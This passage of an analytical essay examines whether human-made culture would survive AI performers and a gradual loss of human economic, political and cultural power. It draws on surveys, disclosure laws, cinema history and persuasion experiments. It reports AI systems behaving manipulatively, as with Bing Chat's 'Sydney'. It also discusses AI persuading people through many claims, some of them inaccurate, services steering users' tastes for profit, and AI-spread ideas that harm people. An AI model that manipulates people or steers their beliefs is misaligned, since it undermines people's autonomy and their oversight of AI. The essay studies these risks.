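Such tests need many viewers because few people respond to any advertisement. If 1% of viewers normally click and a label reduces this to 0.9%, the advertiser loses a tenth of its clicks, but a researcher would need about 160,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A survey of a thousand people would have almost no chance of detecting it.

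Experiments outside video suggest both effects are possible. In the study of advertising text, ratings of ChatGPT-4's work showed signs of both. Music Business Worldwide describes a peer-reviewed study by researchers at Stanford University and Reed College in which people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI, even when a person had composed it. Neither study involved a human face or measured sales.

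### What people object to

Critics of synthetic performers make several different complaints, and fixing one may do nothing for the others. Better models would fix the look of AI scenes, which people like Rampe dislike, and would stop Norwood from lapsing into Cantonese. Honest labels would address the complaint about being fooled. But Particle6 has always said that Norwood is artificial, and the actors and much of the public were still upset.

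The complaint about theft concerns how the technology learned to imitate performances. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, said AI companies had taken members' work "without permission, without compensation and without acknowledgment", according to the Los Angeles Times. A company could meet this objection by training its model only on licensed material, as the video company Moonvalley does, according to Béchard and Kreiman. The union also supports the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give people control over digital replicas of their faces and voices, but the bill would not stop anyone from inventing a face that belongs to nobody.

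Licensing would not save actors' jobs and might make actors easier to replace, since a studio could then use the model without legal risk. The company that sells Norwood has also tried to answer the complaint about jobs. It has the character say in interviews that Norwood refuses roles that would replace real actors and will appear only with other digital performers. But a film with an all-digital cast can still compete for viewers with films that employ people.

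If a company dealt with all these complaints, some viewers would still object. Frank described an AI character as an actor "not giving a performance that's their own". Some viewers admire a performance partly because somebody had to find the grief or courage to give it, and a better model, or a more honestly made one, will not give them that. Béchard and Kreiman's question about a favourite work gives some idea of how common this feeling is. Of the respondents, 62% would like the work less, and poor quality cannot explain this because they already loved it.

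Even that figure probably overstates the objection to machine authorship alone. One respondent chose *Good Will Hunting*, and people imagining that AI had secretly made it may resent the deception or think of the actors who lost their parts. A better question would describe a film labelled as AI-generated, made with licensed data, that nobody could have afforded to make with actors. The 32% whose feelings about their favourite work would not change would presumably accept such a film, and some of the 62% might too.

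### Legal duties to disclose

The European Union's AI Act now requires some of the labels that have mostly been voluntary for books and music. Article 50 of the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, divides responsibility for labelling between the companies that supply AI systems and the people who use them.

Suppliers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Tools that only help with standard editing, or leave the user's material substantially unchanged, are exempt. An amendment gave suppliers until 2 December 2026 to comply if their generators were already on the market. Suppliers must also make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Norwood's website meets that standard with the notice "Tilly is an AI character" above its chat button.

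Professional users must tell the audience about a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they only have to disclose that it contains such material, and in a way that doesn't interfere with enjoying the work. A line in a film's credits might be enough. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt.

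It is unclear how far the deepfake rule covers a character like Norwood. An invented face resembles no existing person, but a video that placed it at a real event could still mislead people. Suppliers would add a hidden mark whether or not the rule applies, but viewers benefit only if a streaming service or browser detects the mark and shows them a notice.

Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who makes an advertisement to disclose conspicuously that it contains a synthetic performer, if they know it does. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which are small sums for a large advertiser. The law exempts audio advertisements and the use of AI only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for films and games if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself, so a trailer for *Misaligned* would probably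 need no label.

These rules require much less disclosure about who wrote a work than about who appears in it. Article 50 requires people to disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A studio could film human actors performing a language model's screenplay without having to tell European audiences, although 57% of YouGov's American respondents called AI scriptwriting unacceptable.

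## Whether human-made culture could outlast the loss of economic and political power

The audiences in all these cases had their own money, and most could vote for their lawmakers. Nobody has yet seen how losing that power would affect demand for human-made culture, so the answer has to rest on argument, history and some arithmetic.

### Why culture has mostly suited people

Until now, culture has depended on people at every stage. They wrote the songs, taught them to their children, repeated the ones they liked and forgot the rest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has kept culture roughly in line with human interests, although nobody planned it. Beliefs, customs and stories compete, and one that badly harms the people who hold it tends to disappear, because those people die, leave or do worse than their neighbours.

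Suppose a village adopts a belief that forbids storing grain. After a bad harvest the villagers starve or move away, and the belief disappears with the village, even if nobody argued against it. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) calls a belief's dependence on the people who hold it "a weak but real guardrail". Dependence has been a weak guardrail in the past, since slave-owning societies depended on slaves for centuries without serving their interests. Being necessary seems to protect people mainly when they are free to refuse.

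AI could take over each of the roles that people have played in culture. In a short workshop paper that builds on the argument about gradual disempowerment, Sahoo divides these roles into producing culture, selecting what reaches an audience, and taking part in the conversations through which people form their beliefs. A printing press could copy a pamphlet, but it could not write one, choose its readers or argue with them about it. AI systems can already do each of these things to some extent.

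People would let AI into these roles because each step looks sensible at the time. Kulveit and colleagues point to low cost, personalisation and network effects. A generated bedtime story costs almost nothing and can feature the child who is listening. Network effects make something more useful as more people use it, so someone whose friends all make their plans through AI assistants may need one to keep up. Personalisation partly works against network effects, because people like to talk about stories they share, and nobody else has read a story generated for one child. That may help human-made works, but a popular AI-made series would have the same advantage.

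Once people no longer make, select or pass on most of culture, harm to people no longer stops a belief or habit from spreading. A way of life that left its followers lonely and childless could still spread, without anyone intending it, if AI systems kept producing and promoting it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people go on creating, but values that support human welfare fade from view because algorithms do not favour them, even though no one censors them.

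*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, mostly disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues. It accepts that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint would no longer apply once machines did the work, but it disputes their claim that people would also lose their influence as the audience.

### Flourishing without influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario of relative disempowerment in which human culture could flourish but still be marginal, much as Indigenous cultures in North America continue today within societies whose direction they have little influence over. People might write better novels than ever for readers who love them, while AI systems produce most of the ideas that guide the economy and the state.

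The comparison helps explain the idea of a thriving but marginal culture, but Indigenous peoples did not become marginal just because others preferred something else. Settlers and governments took their land, and Canada outlawed the potlatch, a ceremonial feast of the Pacific coast, from 1885 to 1951. People kept such traditions through decades of persecution, which is encouraging evidence of how long human-made culture can last without power, but many languages did not survive. The Canadian ban ended partly because Indigenous people could appeal to other human beings, who eventually changed their minds. Nobody knows whether institutions run by AI would respond to such appeals.

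### How the economy, the state and culture affect one another

People have often used one part of society to correct problems in another. Factory workers who could not get better conditions from their employers campaigned for laws requiring those conditions, and novelists and newspapers helped by describing how the workers lived.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such corrections would remain reliable. AI would replace people in the economy, the state and culture at the same time and for similar reasons, so people might not keep a strong enough position in any of them to defend the others. Power in one area can also be used to weaken people's position in another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on media that make the change seem natural, and friendlier laws then bring it more profit. Each loss also makes the next harder to resist,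 because people with less money and less trustworthy information find it harder to organise.

Culture depends on economic and political power. Governments write copyright law, support orchestras and decide what schools teach. Companies and their customers pay for nearly everything else. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that Western states have treated their citizens well because they needed them as workers and soldiers.

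*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, compares a government funded by AI revenue with one funded by oil. Neither depends much on its citizens' work, so neither has much reason to please them. The paper weakens its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend a lot of their oil money on their citizens, who are mostly not poor but have little say in government, which makes them a fair example of relative disempowerment. Norway, by contrast, was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which supports the paper's advice to pass the necessary laws before the revenue arrives.

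In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out feedback that slows it, such as political movements against AI. Film and music give him some support. Actors won limits on synthetic performers, and Australia's chart compilers changed their rules within months of a hit with AI vocals. But the actors could bargain because studios still need them, and striking would give people no leverage if nobody needed their work.

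### The case for cultural independence

An employer who can get the same work from a cheaper machine has little reason to keep paying a person, but audiences choose differently. Stronger engines give chess fans no reason to stop watching people, because the fans never watched for the strongest moves. Even if machines outcompeted people at every job, people would still decide for themselves what they enjoy, so the loss of work would not by itself reduce demand for human-made culture. Demand might grow, since people would have more free time and many kinds of culture, such as choral singing, cost little.

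Small communities also keep traditions alive without much power over the society around them. The Amish in America have preserved a German dialect and a distinctive way of life while other people ran the economy and the government. But they own their farms, and they can live apart from the majority partly because its courts protect them. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force them to keep their children in school beyond the eighth grade.

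People who own property may keep their economic power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI does all the work without earning wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, competition among systems that are cheap to copy could push those wages very low, and governments could tax away more than half of what remained. AI might then supply most culture, but nearly all the demand would still come from people, so producers would have to please them.

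People who lose their jobs could still have money from what they own, provided they keep real control of it. Duvenaud's counterexample is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also cites kings who once held absolute power and became figureheads. These examples show that formal ownership or authority can lose much of its value. In both cases, though, the power went to other people, and the new industrialists still wanted portraits, novels and concerts. Duvenaud also says it is plausible that people would go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

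Even if people as a whole stay rich, most individuals might not. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* says its argument suggests that wealth would be highly concentrated among a small fraction of people. Human-made culture could survive on the patronage of a few hundred families, as Haydn's music once depended on the Esterházys. But its patrons would control it, and everyone else would have little part in it except as a non-paying audience.

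Governments could prevent this by giving people money or assets. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas worried about people who depend on a monthly cheque from whoever is in office, and thought giving them shares would be safer. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests taxing AI to give people money that they must invest, and letting them spend only the returns. Shareholders would not have to ask for their income every year, although a hostile government could still confiscate their shares.

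Without some such income, people could not keep human-made culture going just by buying it from one another. As Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, pointed out, people buy things from the machine economy, but the machine economy has no demand for human singers. Suppose people earned money only from one another and spent a tenth of it on machine-made goods each time it changed hands. After ten rounds, only about 35% of the original money would still be circulating among them.

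### What happens to spending on human-made culture

Human-made culture's share of all spending is the product of three numbers: people's share of all spending, the share of their spending that goes to culture, and the share of that cultural spending that goes to human makers.

In a hypothetical economy, people do all the spending. They spend 5% of their money on culture, and 90% of that goes to human makers, so human-made culture accounts for 4.5% of all spending (0.05 × 0.9). Later, AI systems and the organisations they run do most of the spending, and people's share falls to 10%. People now spend 10% of their money on culture, and human makers still get 90% of that, but human-made culture falls to 0.9% of all spending (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9).

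If the economy has meanwhile grown twentyfold, spending on human-made culture has still quadrupled. The table assumes that total spending rises from 100 to 2,000 while population and prices stay the same. The last three rows each change one number in the later case.

| Situation | People's share of spending | Part spent on culture | Part going to human makers | Human-made culture's share | Amount |
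|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| Later | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.9% | 18 |
| Later, with less spent on culture | 10% | 2.5% | 90% | 0.225% | 4.5 |
| Later, with most cultural spending going to AI work | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% | 4 |
| Later, with people much poorer | 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.09% | 1.8 |

In the main later case, people have a tenth of an economy twenty times the size, so they are twice as rich as before. They also spend a larger part of their money on culture, so the amount going to human makers would rise with any growth of more than fivefold. Human-made culture can therefore survive a huge fall in its share of total spending, and its makers can even be better off. In the last row, people have only a fifth of their original income, and the amount spent on human-made culture falls by 60% even though they prefer it as much as ever.

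Imas gives some grounds for supposing that people would double the share they spend on culture. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much wider for entertainment, education and eating out. He also cites a study of economic history that attributes over 75% of shifts in spending between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices.

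However, these categories are much broader than human-made culture, and Trammell's objection that inventors keep supplying other things to buy applies here too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that the share spent on performers such as singers would stay negligible, though he said it could go either way. In the example, a lower share could still be enough, since human makers would receive as much as at the start even if people spent only 2.5% on culture.

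Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much culture people get. If people spend four times as much on concerts, but musicians don't play more often and no more people become musicians, the number of concerts stays the same and the extra money only raises musicians' pay. Higher pay would still help human-made culture last, because a well-paid occupation attracts people to replace those who leave.

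Influence depends more on human-made culture's share of total spending than on the amount spent. Before AI systems had their own budgets, all the money for ideas, entertainment and persuasion came from people. Suppose AI systems and their organisations spend 5% of their budgets on advertising, lobbying and media. Since they do 90% of all spending, this is 4.5% of the total, five times the 0.9% spent on human-made culture. A novelist could earn more than ever and still have much less influence on what the society believes.

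The 90% that goes to human makers may also overstate how much people control. It includes payments to novelists who let a model choose the plot, as long as buyers count them as the makers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even as the teams' work fits human values less and less. Payments to human makers could then hold steady while their creative control declined.

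A small share can also eventually threaten survival if growth makes some resource scarce. Duvenaud expects a long period in which the average person enjoys cheap goods and excellent services, followed by competition with machines for something basic such as land or energy. In the invented economy, if land takes the same part of total spending as before, its price will rise twentyfold while people's incomes only double. People who spend the same part of their income on land could then afford only a tenth as much of it. Actors need somewhere to live and a theatre to perform in, so the fourfold increase in spending on their work could be worth much less than it appears.

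### What demand cannot secure by itself

#### Channels

A reader who wants a human-written novel has to find out that it exists. The owner of a recommendation system that decides what most people see, as on streaming services, can make human-made work easy or hard to find. Audiences can also find it through friends, clubs, fairs and newsletters, as small groups of enthusiasts already do, but these channels seldom reach people who aren't already looking.

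Sahoo proposes an index that would record losses of this kind. It is a weighted average of four scores: how much widely consumed culture is created mainly by people, how many decisions about its distribution are made by people, how much of cultural life takes place between people, and how diverse AI-generated and AI-selected culture is. Measuring the first by attention rather than money would usefully supplement the spending example. But the average could hide a severe loss in one area. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 for creation, 0.1 for distribution and 0.5 for each of the others has an index of 0.5, the same as a country that scores 0.5 on everything, even though people in the first country have nearly lost control of distribution. The separate scores would be more informative, if anyone could collect them reliably.

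#### Law

Buyers can reward an author, but they need a state that is still responsive to them to grant copyright, enforce contracts and require labels. Trammell expects the rules that reserve legislation, judging and jury service for people to be temporary, because AI-run political systems would eventually outcompete the alternatives once they were much more efficient. People might still hold elections but have little power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people retain formal authority after losing effective influence.

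Government money would not solve the problem if it came with conditions. Duvenaud told Wilbin that in a society living on a fixed pool of transfers, one group could gain only at another's expense, and the government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support. A theatre company and a religious school might each have to argue that the other was a waste of money. He admits that people could avoid this competition if they persuaded the government, or the AI systems, to enlarge the pool. Artists already compete for grants, but most people in their audiences earn wages and can buy tickets without official approval.

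#### Training

Concertgoers pay for skills that the performer may have started learning twenty years earlier, but they have little reason to pay for training a six-year-old who might play for their grandchildren. Parents, schools and paid junior work usually cover the cost of that training. Many chess grandmasters earn their living by teaching, and composers can learn their trade by writing music for advertisements and films.

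Machines may take junior artists' work first, because buyers care least about who made it. If a young composer needs ten years of small commissions before people will pay for music because she wrote it, strong demand for famous composers will not replace those commissions. The decline could go unnoticed for decades while established artists kept audiences happy, and by the time they retired, there might be few people left to teach their successors. Wealthy audiences could prevent this if they noticed early and paid for schools and apprenticeships, but that would take planning as well as demand.

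#### Culture among machines

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to develop culture among themselves as they deal more with one another. The systems could come to share conventions, values and ways of communicating that people neither take part in nor understand. Demand for human-made novels would not prevent this, because readers who refuse machine-written books would still have no say in the conventions a publisher's AI and a printer's AI use to bargain.

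Sahoo's early example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Reports of this spread through news articles and social media, which were likely to become training material for later models, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave the same way. Sahoo describes this as culture spreading through AI training rather than through people. But people did much of the spreading, since users provoked the behaviour, journalists wrote about it and researchers prompted it again. The case is better evidence of a possible route for culture between generations of AI models than of machines developing a culture on their own.

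*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that human demand would limit even culture among machines. People with money would prefer AI systems that were good for them, so AI systems whose conventions harmed people would be at a disadvantage. That could work where people can see the harm and trace it to its source. The notes concede that matters would be "a lot worse", and that "very anti-human cultures could evolve", if people had lost both their economic power and their legal protection.

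### Whether a smaller share leaves people worse off

People can lose influence over society as a whole and still have good lives. Most citizens of large countries already have almost no individual influence on national policy, yet many live well because the law protects them. In the invented economy, people were twice as rich when they accounted for a tenth of total spending as when they accounted for all of it. A culture also doesn't need a large share of the world's money. Iceland has about 400,000 people and a flourishing literature.

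If AI systems reliably acted in people's interests, people might do better by giving up some decisions. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand control to more capable and better-motivated systems could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. On this view, a person could leave decisions about taxation and traffic to AI, spend the afternoon at a poetry reading, and lose nothing of value.

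Much depends on whether people could regain the power they had lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. People can lose some influence and still be able to take it back. For example, someone who hands their savings to a manager has less day-to-day control, but remains in charge if they can understand the results and withdraw the money. If people could neither understand what machines were doing nor take back control, their comfort would depend on systems that did not have to keep providing it.

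The two sides disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, a figure that includes faster routes to disaster such as an AI takeover. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what their makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. These estimates concern different events, and neither comes from a testable model.

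Iceland is a comforting example partly because Icelanders have their own parliament, courts and schools. Their share of the world economy is tiny, but they can decide to teach their children the sagas without asking a larger power. People who had a tenth of a machine-run economy but no government of their own might be richer than any Icelander today and still need permission to teach their children their own culture.

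## Whether audiences would go on wanting human makers

People could keep their money and their votes and still lose interest in human-made culture. In the spending example, this loss of interest alone cut human makers' earnings below their starting level, even though their audience had grown richer.

Tastes change, and people get most of theirs from the culture around them. Two older technologies show how audiences responded when a machine took over part of an art.

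### Cinema musicians and recorded sound

Silent films usually had live music. In 1926 about 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas, a fifth of the members of the American Federation of Musicians, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the magazine of the union's New York branch. Films with recorded sound began to replace silent ones the next year. The equipment cost a cinema $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra cost close to $50,000 a year. An owner who dismissed such an orchestra could recover the cost of the equipment within four months.

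In October 1929 the union placed an advertisement in some 600 newspapers. It showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled, as TIME's *Weber v. Robots* reported at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *In 1930 Robots Were Stealing Musicians' Jobs* quotes the campaign's description of music as "an emotional art, a form of social intercourse, and hence dependent upon human contact". In 1931, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, the union's president, Joseph Weber, predicted that the public "will tire of mechanical music and will want the real thing", and Altman now makes much the same prediction about AI.

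Readers could join the union's Music Defense League by sending in a coupon, and the union claimed 1,785,229 members after sixty days, according to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018). But cinema attendance rose from 50 million a week in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, or about 50 tickets a week for each League member. The campaign had cost an estimated $1.1 million by the end of 1931. New York musicians tried picketing and a boycott in 1936 but gave up the following July without bringing the orchestras back.

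More than half of American cinema musicians had lost their jobs by 1931, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931). To separate the effect of sound films from that of the Depression, the bureau studied Washington, D.C., which it believed had suffered less than other cities of its size. Cinemas for white audiences there had cut 108 of their 178 musicians, and those for Black audiences had cut 21 of 23. Of the 101 white musicians the bureau tried to trace, 11 had found full-time work in music and 22 had no job.

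The losses were very uneven. Washington's three grandest cinemas, which also put on variety acts and occasional orchestral concerts, kept 61 of their 78 musicians for the winter season. The other 33 cinemas in the bureau's survey of white theatres cut their permanent musicians from 92 to nine. A contract between the union and the owners set these numbers, so they don't directly measure what audiences wanted. But they fit the pattern in streaming, where musicians are safest if people come to watch them and most at risk if they supply background music.

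The campaign shows that a signature can mean little, but it was not a clean test of whether people preferred live music. People who bought tickets for talking films wanted to hear the actors speak, and by mid-1930 every cinema in Washington had switched to sound. Recorded music could also be the better product. Black Gate quotes a Wisconsin newspaper calling it as good as most local orchestras, and a Montana one praising it for reaching isolated towns and people who could not afford live music.

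People had composed and played all of the recorded music that cinemas used. Weber counted about 250 studio musicians in Hollywood, according to *Labor Troubles*, a history of the period. Cinema audiences gave up the presence of musicians, which is a smaller change than giving up human authorship. Weber was partly right about the demand for live music, since people still pay to hear orchestras in concert halls, but that demand did not save the jobs of musicians in neighbourhood cinemas.

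### Photography and the value of originals

Optimists prefer the example of photography. Anny Shaw, writing for Art Basel in July 2026, and Brinkhof (2026), in *How AI Will Make Art Worse*, argue that painters responded to the camera by painting the world as they experienced it, which a camera could not do, instead of competing to make accurate likenesses. This change led to Impressionism and later movements.

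If that is right, demand for painting survived partly because buyers who had admired a good likeness learned to admire a painter's individual way of seeing. The camera was only one of the causes of Impressionism, which also included paint in tubes and Japanese prints. Painters of miniature portraits, whose customers mainly wanted a likeness, lost most of their trade.

Brinkhof expects AI to push artists in the same direction. He predicts they will make work so personal and rough that it could not pass for a machine's, including novels published as unedited first drafts. But while a camera could not imitate the Impressionists' new style, an image generator can imitate a style once it has enough examples, and can add mistakes on request. Brinkhof recognises part of this problem, and says artists will have to keep reinventing themselves because a consistent style is easy to copy. Audiences may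 not keep up, since people need time to learn to love a new way of painting.

The comparison with photography also fails on creative control. A photographer chose where to point the camera and which picture to keep. One program can now write requests for another and select from the results, so a picture can reach the public without a person making either kind of choice.

How strongly people prefer originals to good copies has varied over time. Museums in nineteenth-century Europe and America proudly displayed plaster casts of famous statues. Although the casts were still as accurate in the twentieth century, many of these museums stored or got rid of them, often because curators had come to think that visitors should see originals, even minor ones.

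This history supports the hope that people will value human work more as imitations become common. It also suggests that this preference depends partly on museums, dealers and teachers who tell people what deserves their attention. The people doing that work could argue with one another and change their minds. The preference they helped strengthen could weaken if AI systems took over recommending and explaining art.

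### Whether the preference is already changing

The direct evidence is thin and mixed. Between Deezer's two surveys, the share of streaming users who wanted to filter out AI music fell by four percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce if the surveys had similar numbers of streaming users. But the wish to be told about AI music hardly changed, and Luminate found that interest in AI music was falling.

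Comparisons by age are mixed. De Rooij's analysis and Luminate's survey suggest that younger people mind AI work less, but in YouGov's survey, adults under 30 minded an AI-generated character more than people slightly older did. Even a consistent gap could be due to age itself rather than a difference between generations.

Familiarity with AI art may also matter. In Scott Alexander's picture test, the few AI art professionals and enthusiasts were much less inclined to think their favourite picture was human-made, but their attitudes may have come before their experience with AI art.

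Researchers could learn more by repeating one label experiment every year with the same works and new participants. If 20-year-olds in 2031 marked down works labelled as AI-made less than 20-year-olds did in 2026, age could not explain the change. To study the effect of exposure, researchers could give a random half of participants a month of AI-generated serials and then test everyone.

### The Xhosa prophecy

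Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, fears that people could adopt beliefs that destroy them, which would be worse than a change in fashion. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* opens with an example from southern Africa in 1856, when a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. Kulveit says nobody believes the prophecy today because it destroyed the community that believed it.

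He compares harmful beliefs to diseases. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly has little chance to spread, which limits how deadly a successful virus can be. This limit applies only to the species the virus depends on. A virus that lives mainly in bats can be extremely deadly to people because it doesn't need them to keep spreading.

In the same way, an idea that spread mainly among AI systems could ruin the people who came into contact with it and still keep spreading. Kulveit gives a harmless early example, a recipe that cooks would not have kept passing on by themselves. In May 2024 Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. It had taken the advice from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

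Kulveit thinks the danger is more likely to come from ideas that persuade people to spend their resources spreading those ideas through AI than from a repeat of the cattle-killing, which he doesn't expect. Money and political rights would not protect people whose preferences had been changed by such ideas. "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle," he writes. He also thinks disempowerment would probably feel fine, because the culture would give people reasons to see it as moral progress.

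Audiences could stop wanting human-made art without any disaster. Readers might come to regard a preference for human novelists as a prejudice and feel proud of having outgrown it. They would still have the power Sanderson describes to refuse machine art, but they would no longer want to use it.

### Objections to the argument

Several readers challenged Kulveit in the comments on his essay. One argued that most of the world's ideas have never depended on Xhosa brains, so by Kulveit's reasoning the world's culture should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa, yet more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. Another asked why ideas that don't depend on a group of people would be hostile to them rather than indifferent.

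The most alarming reading of Kulveit's essay goes too far, because removing a limit on harmful ideas does not create a force that favours them. His claim that a culture of AI systems "could be arbitrarily bad for humans" is about what could survive. How likely that is depends on which ideas arise and whether anyone weeds out the harmful ones. But indifference would be enough to damage human-made culture, for example if AI systems simply stopped recommending human novelists' books.

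The old limit was also weaker than the Xhosa story suggests. People could check the prophecy, and it failed within about a year. Beliefs that do damage slowly or unpredictably can last much longer. One reader gave the example of Chinese alchemists, who made poisonous elixirs of immortality for centuries. Nobody would starve if readers drifted toward AI-written novels, so this limit never protected the preference for human authors.

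Another reader complained that writing about gradual disempowerment is too abstract and asked how things would go wrong. Kulveit replied that people might, for example, give their resources to AI systems as humanity's rightful successors, retreat into machines that supply constant pleasure, or accept more and more limits on their freedom in the name of preventing harm. These examples are clear enough to discuss, but Kulveit says more about what people might come to believe than about how AI would convince them.

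One reply was that such things could happen but would not be a special crisis, because people have always used their resources badly. In its example, people own stars. Amy leaves hers to a digital copy of herself that changes into something alien, and the stars produce nothing of human value. Bob settles his with happy human communities, and Charles uses the same resources to support a hundred times as many. If Bob's communities count as one unit of value, Amy loses one unit compared with Bob, but Bob loses 99 compared with Charles.

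The arithmetic is right if only the total matters. But Bob could still learn from Charles and do better, whereas Amy's successor doesn't want to return to what Amy valued. People may be unable to regret a lasting change in their preferences the way they can regret ordinary waste.

Social media is a useful comparison because platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them stay sane or powerful. One reader thought it most plausible that this is harmful but not catastrophic. The same reader guessed that the catastrophic version of Kulveit's threat had perhaps a 10% chance of happening if people had trustworthy AI advisers to help them resist manipulation.

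Another objection was that people with money could easily keep a harmful AI culture out of their lives unless AI became superhumanly persuasive. One reply was that the philosopher Will MacAskill is not superhumanly persuasive, yet he has helped develop ideas that led many people to give away wealth or change careers. Culture can change people's goals through years of books, friendships and institutions, without one irresistible argument.

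### How well AI persuades people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

The human persuaders in the first experiment included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Their conversations raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

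When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so the unrestricted AI seems to have won largely by making more claims.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

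Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. If the remaining effects added up, seven conversations with the AI would shift opinions in the long run about as much as one does immediately. They may not add up, and few people outside a paid study would sit through seven 14-minute arguments on one subject. But someone who talks to an AI every day could hear the same view far more often than that.

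The experiments concerned policies and charity, and taste may be harder to change by argument, since facts seldom make anyone enjoy a song. But the belief that it matters who wrote the song is more open to argument. An AI could truthfully tell a listener that many famous singers don't write their own material, and ask why a model's songs should be any different.

Hackenburg and colleagues could use the same method to test whether talking with an AI changes how much people care about human authorship. Participants would rate the statement "I care whether a person wrote the books I read" before and after the conversation, then choose some months later between novels labelled as human-written or AI-written. Telling participants that the persuader is an AI might not protect them from being persuaded, since the paper cites earlier work in which labels did not make AI-written messages less persuasive.

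### Satisfying a taste and steering it

A company can profit from a recommendation system that satisfies people's tastes by finding more of what they already like, or from one that steers their tastes by changing what they will like later.

Suppose a music service pays human musicians a third of a cent per play and pays nobody for songs it generates itself. If it moves 300 of a listener's monthly plays to its own songs, it saves $1. With 10 million such listeners it would save $10 million a month, so it would have a reason to encourage a taste for generated music even if no listeners had asked for it.

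If listeners began choosing more generated songs, a streaming service could not tell from play counts alone whether the songs had improved or listeners had grown used to them. To find out, it could recommend more generated music to a random half of its users for six months, then give everyone the same neutral recommendations. If the first group still chose more generated songs than the other half, the earlier recommendations had probably changed their taste.

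Steering people's tastes isn't always bad. Parents, teachers and radio presenters all do it, and dealers helped persuade the public to buy Impressionist paintings. People are often grateful later. But they could usually see who was making a recommendation, and there were competing recommendations from other people. A listener who gets nearly all their music from one service has less protection, particularly if the service doesn't explain its choices.

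A change of taste in favour of AI work might also be an improvement for audiences. The teenagers in Luminate's survey may enjoy things that their grandparents have not learned to enjoy. It is hard for people to judge whether their own taste has improved, because they use their present taste to make the comparison.

### Governing a change that people may not notice

Sahoo calls the extreme case "memetic capture", in which AI systems gradually take over how communities make, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they cannot recognise what has happened. People notice when they lose a job, but when their taste changes they just want different things. Sahoo therefore argues that boycotts, public consultations and elections are not enough, since they all depend on people noticing a loss and objecting to it.

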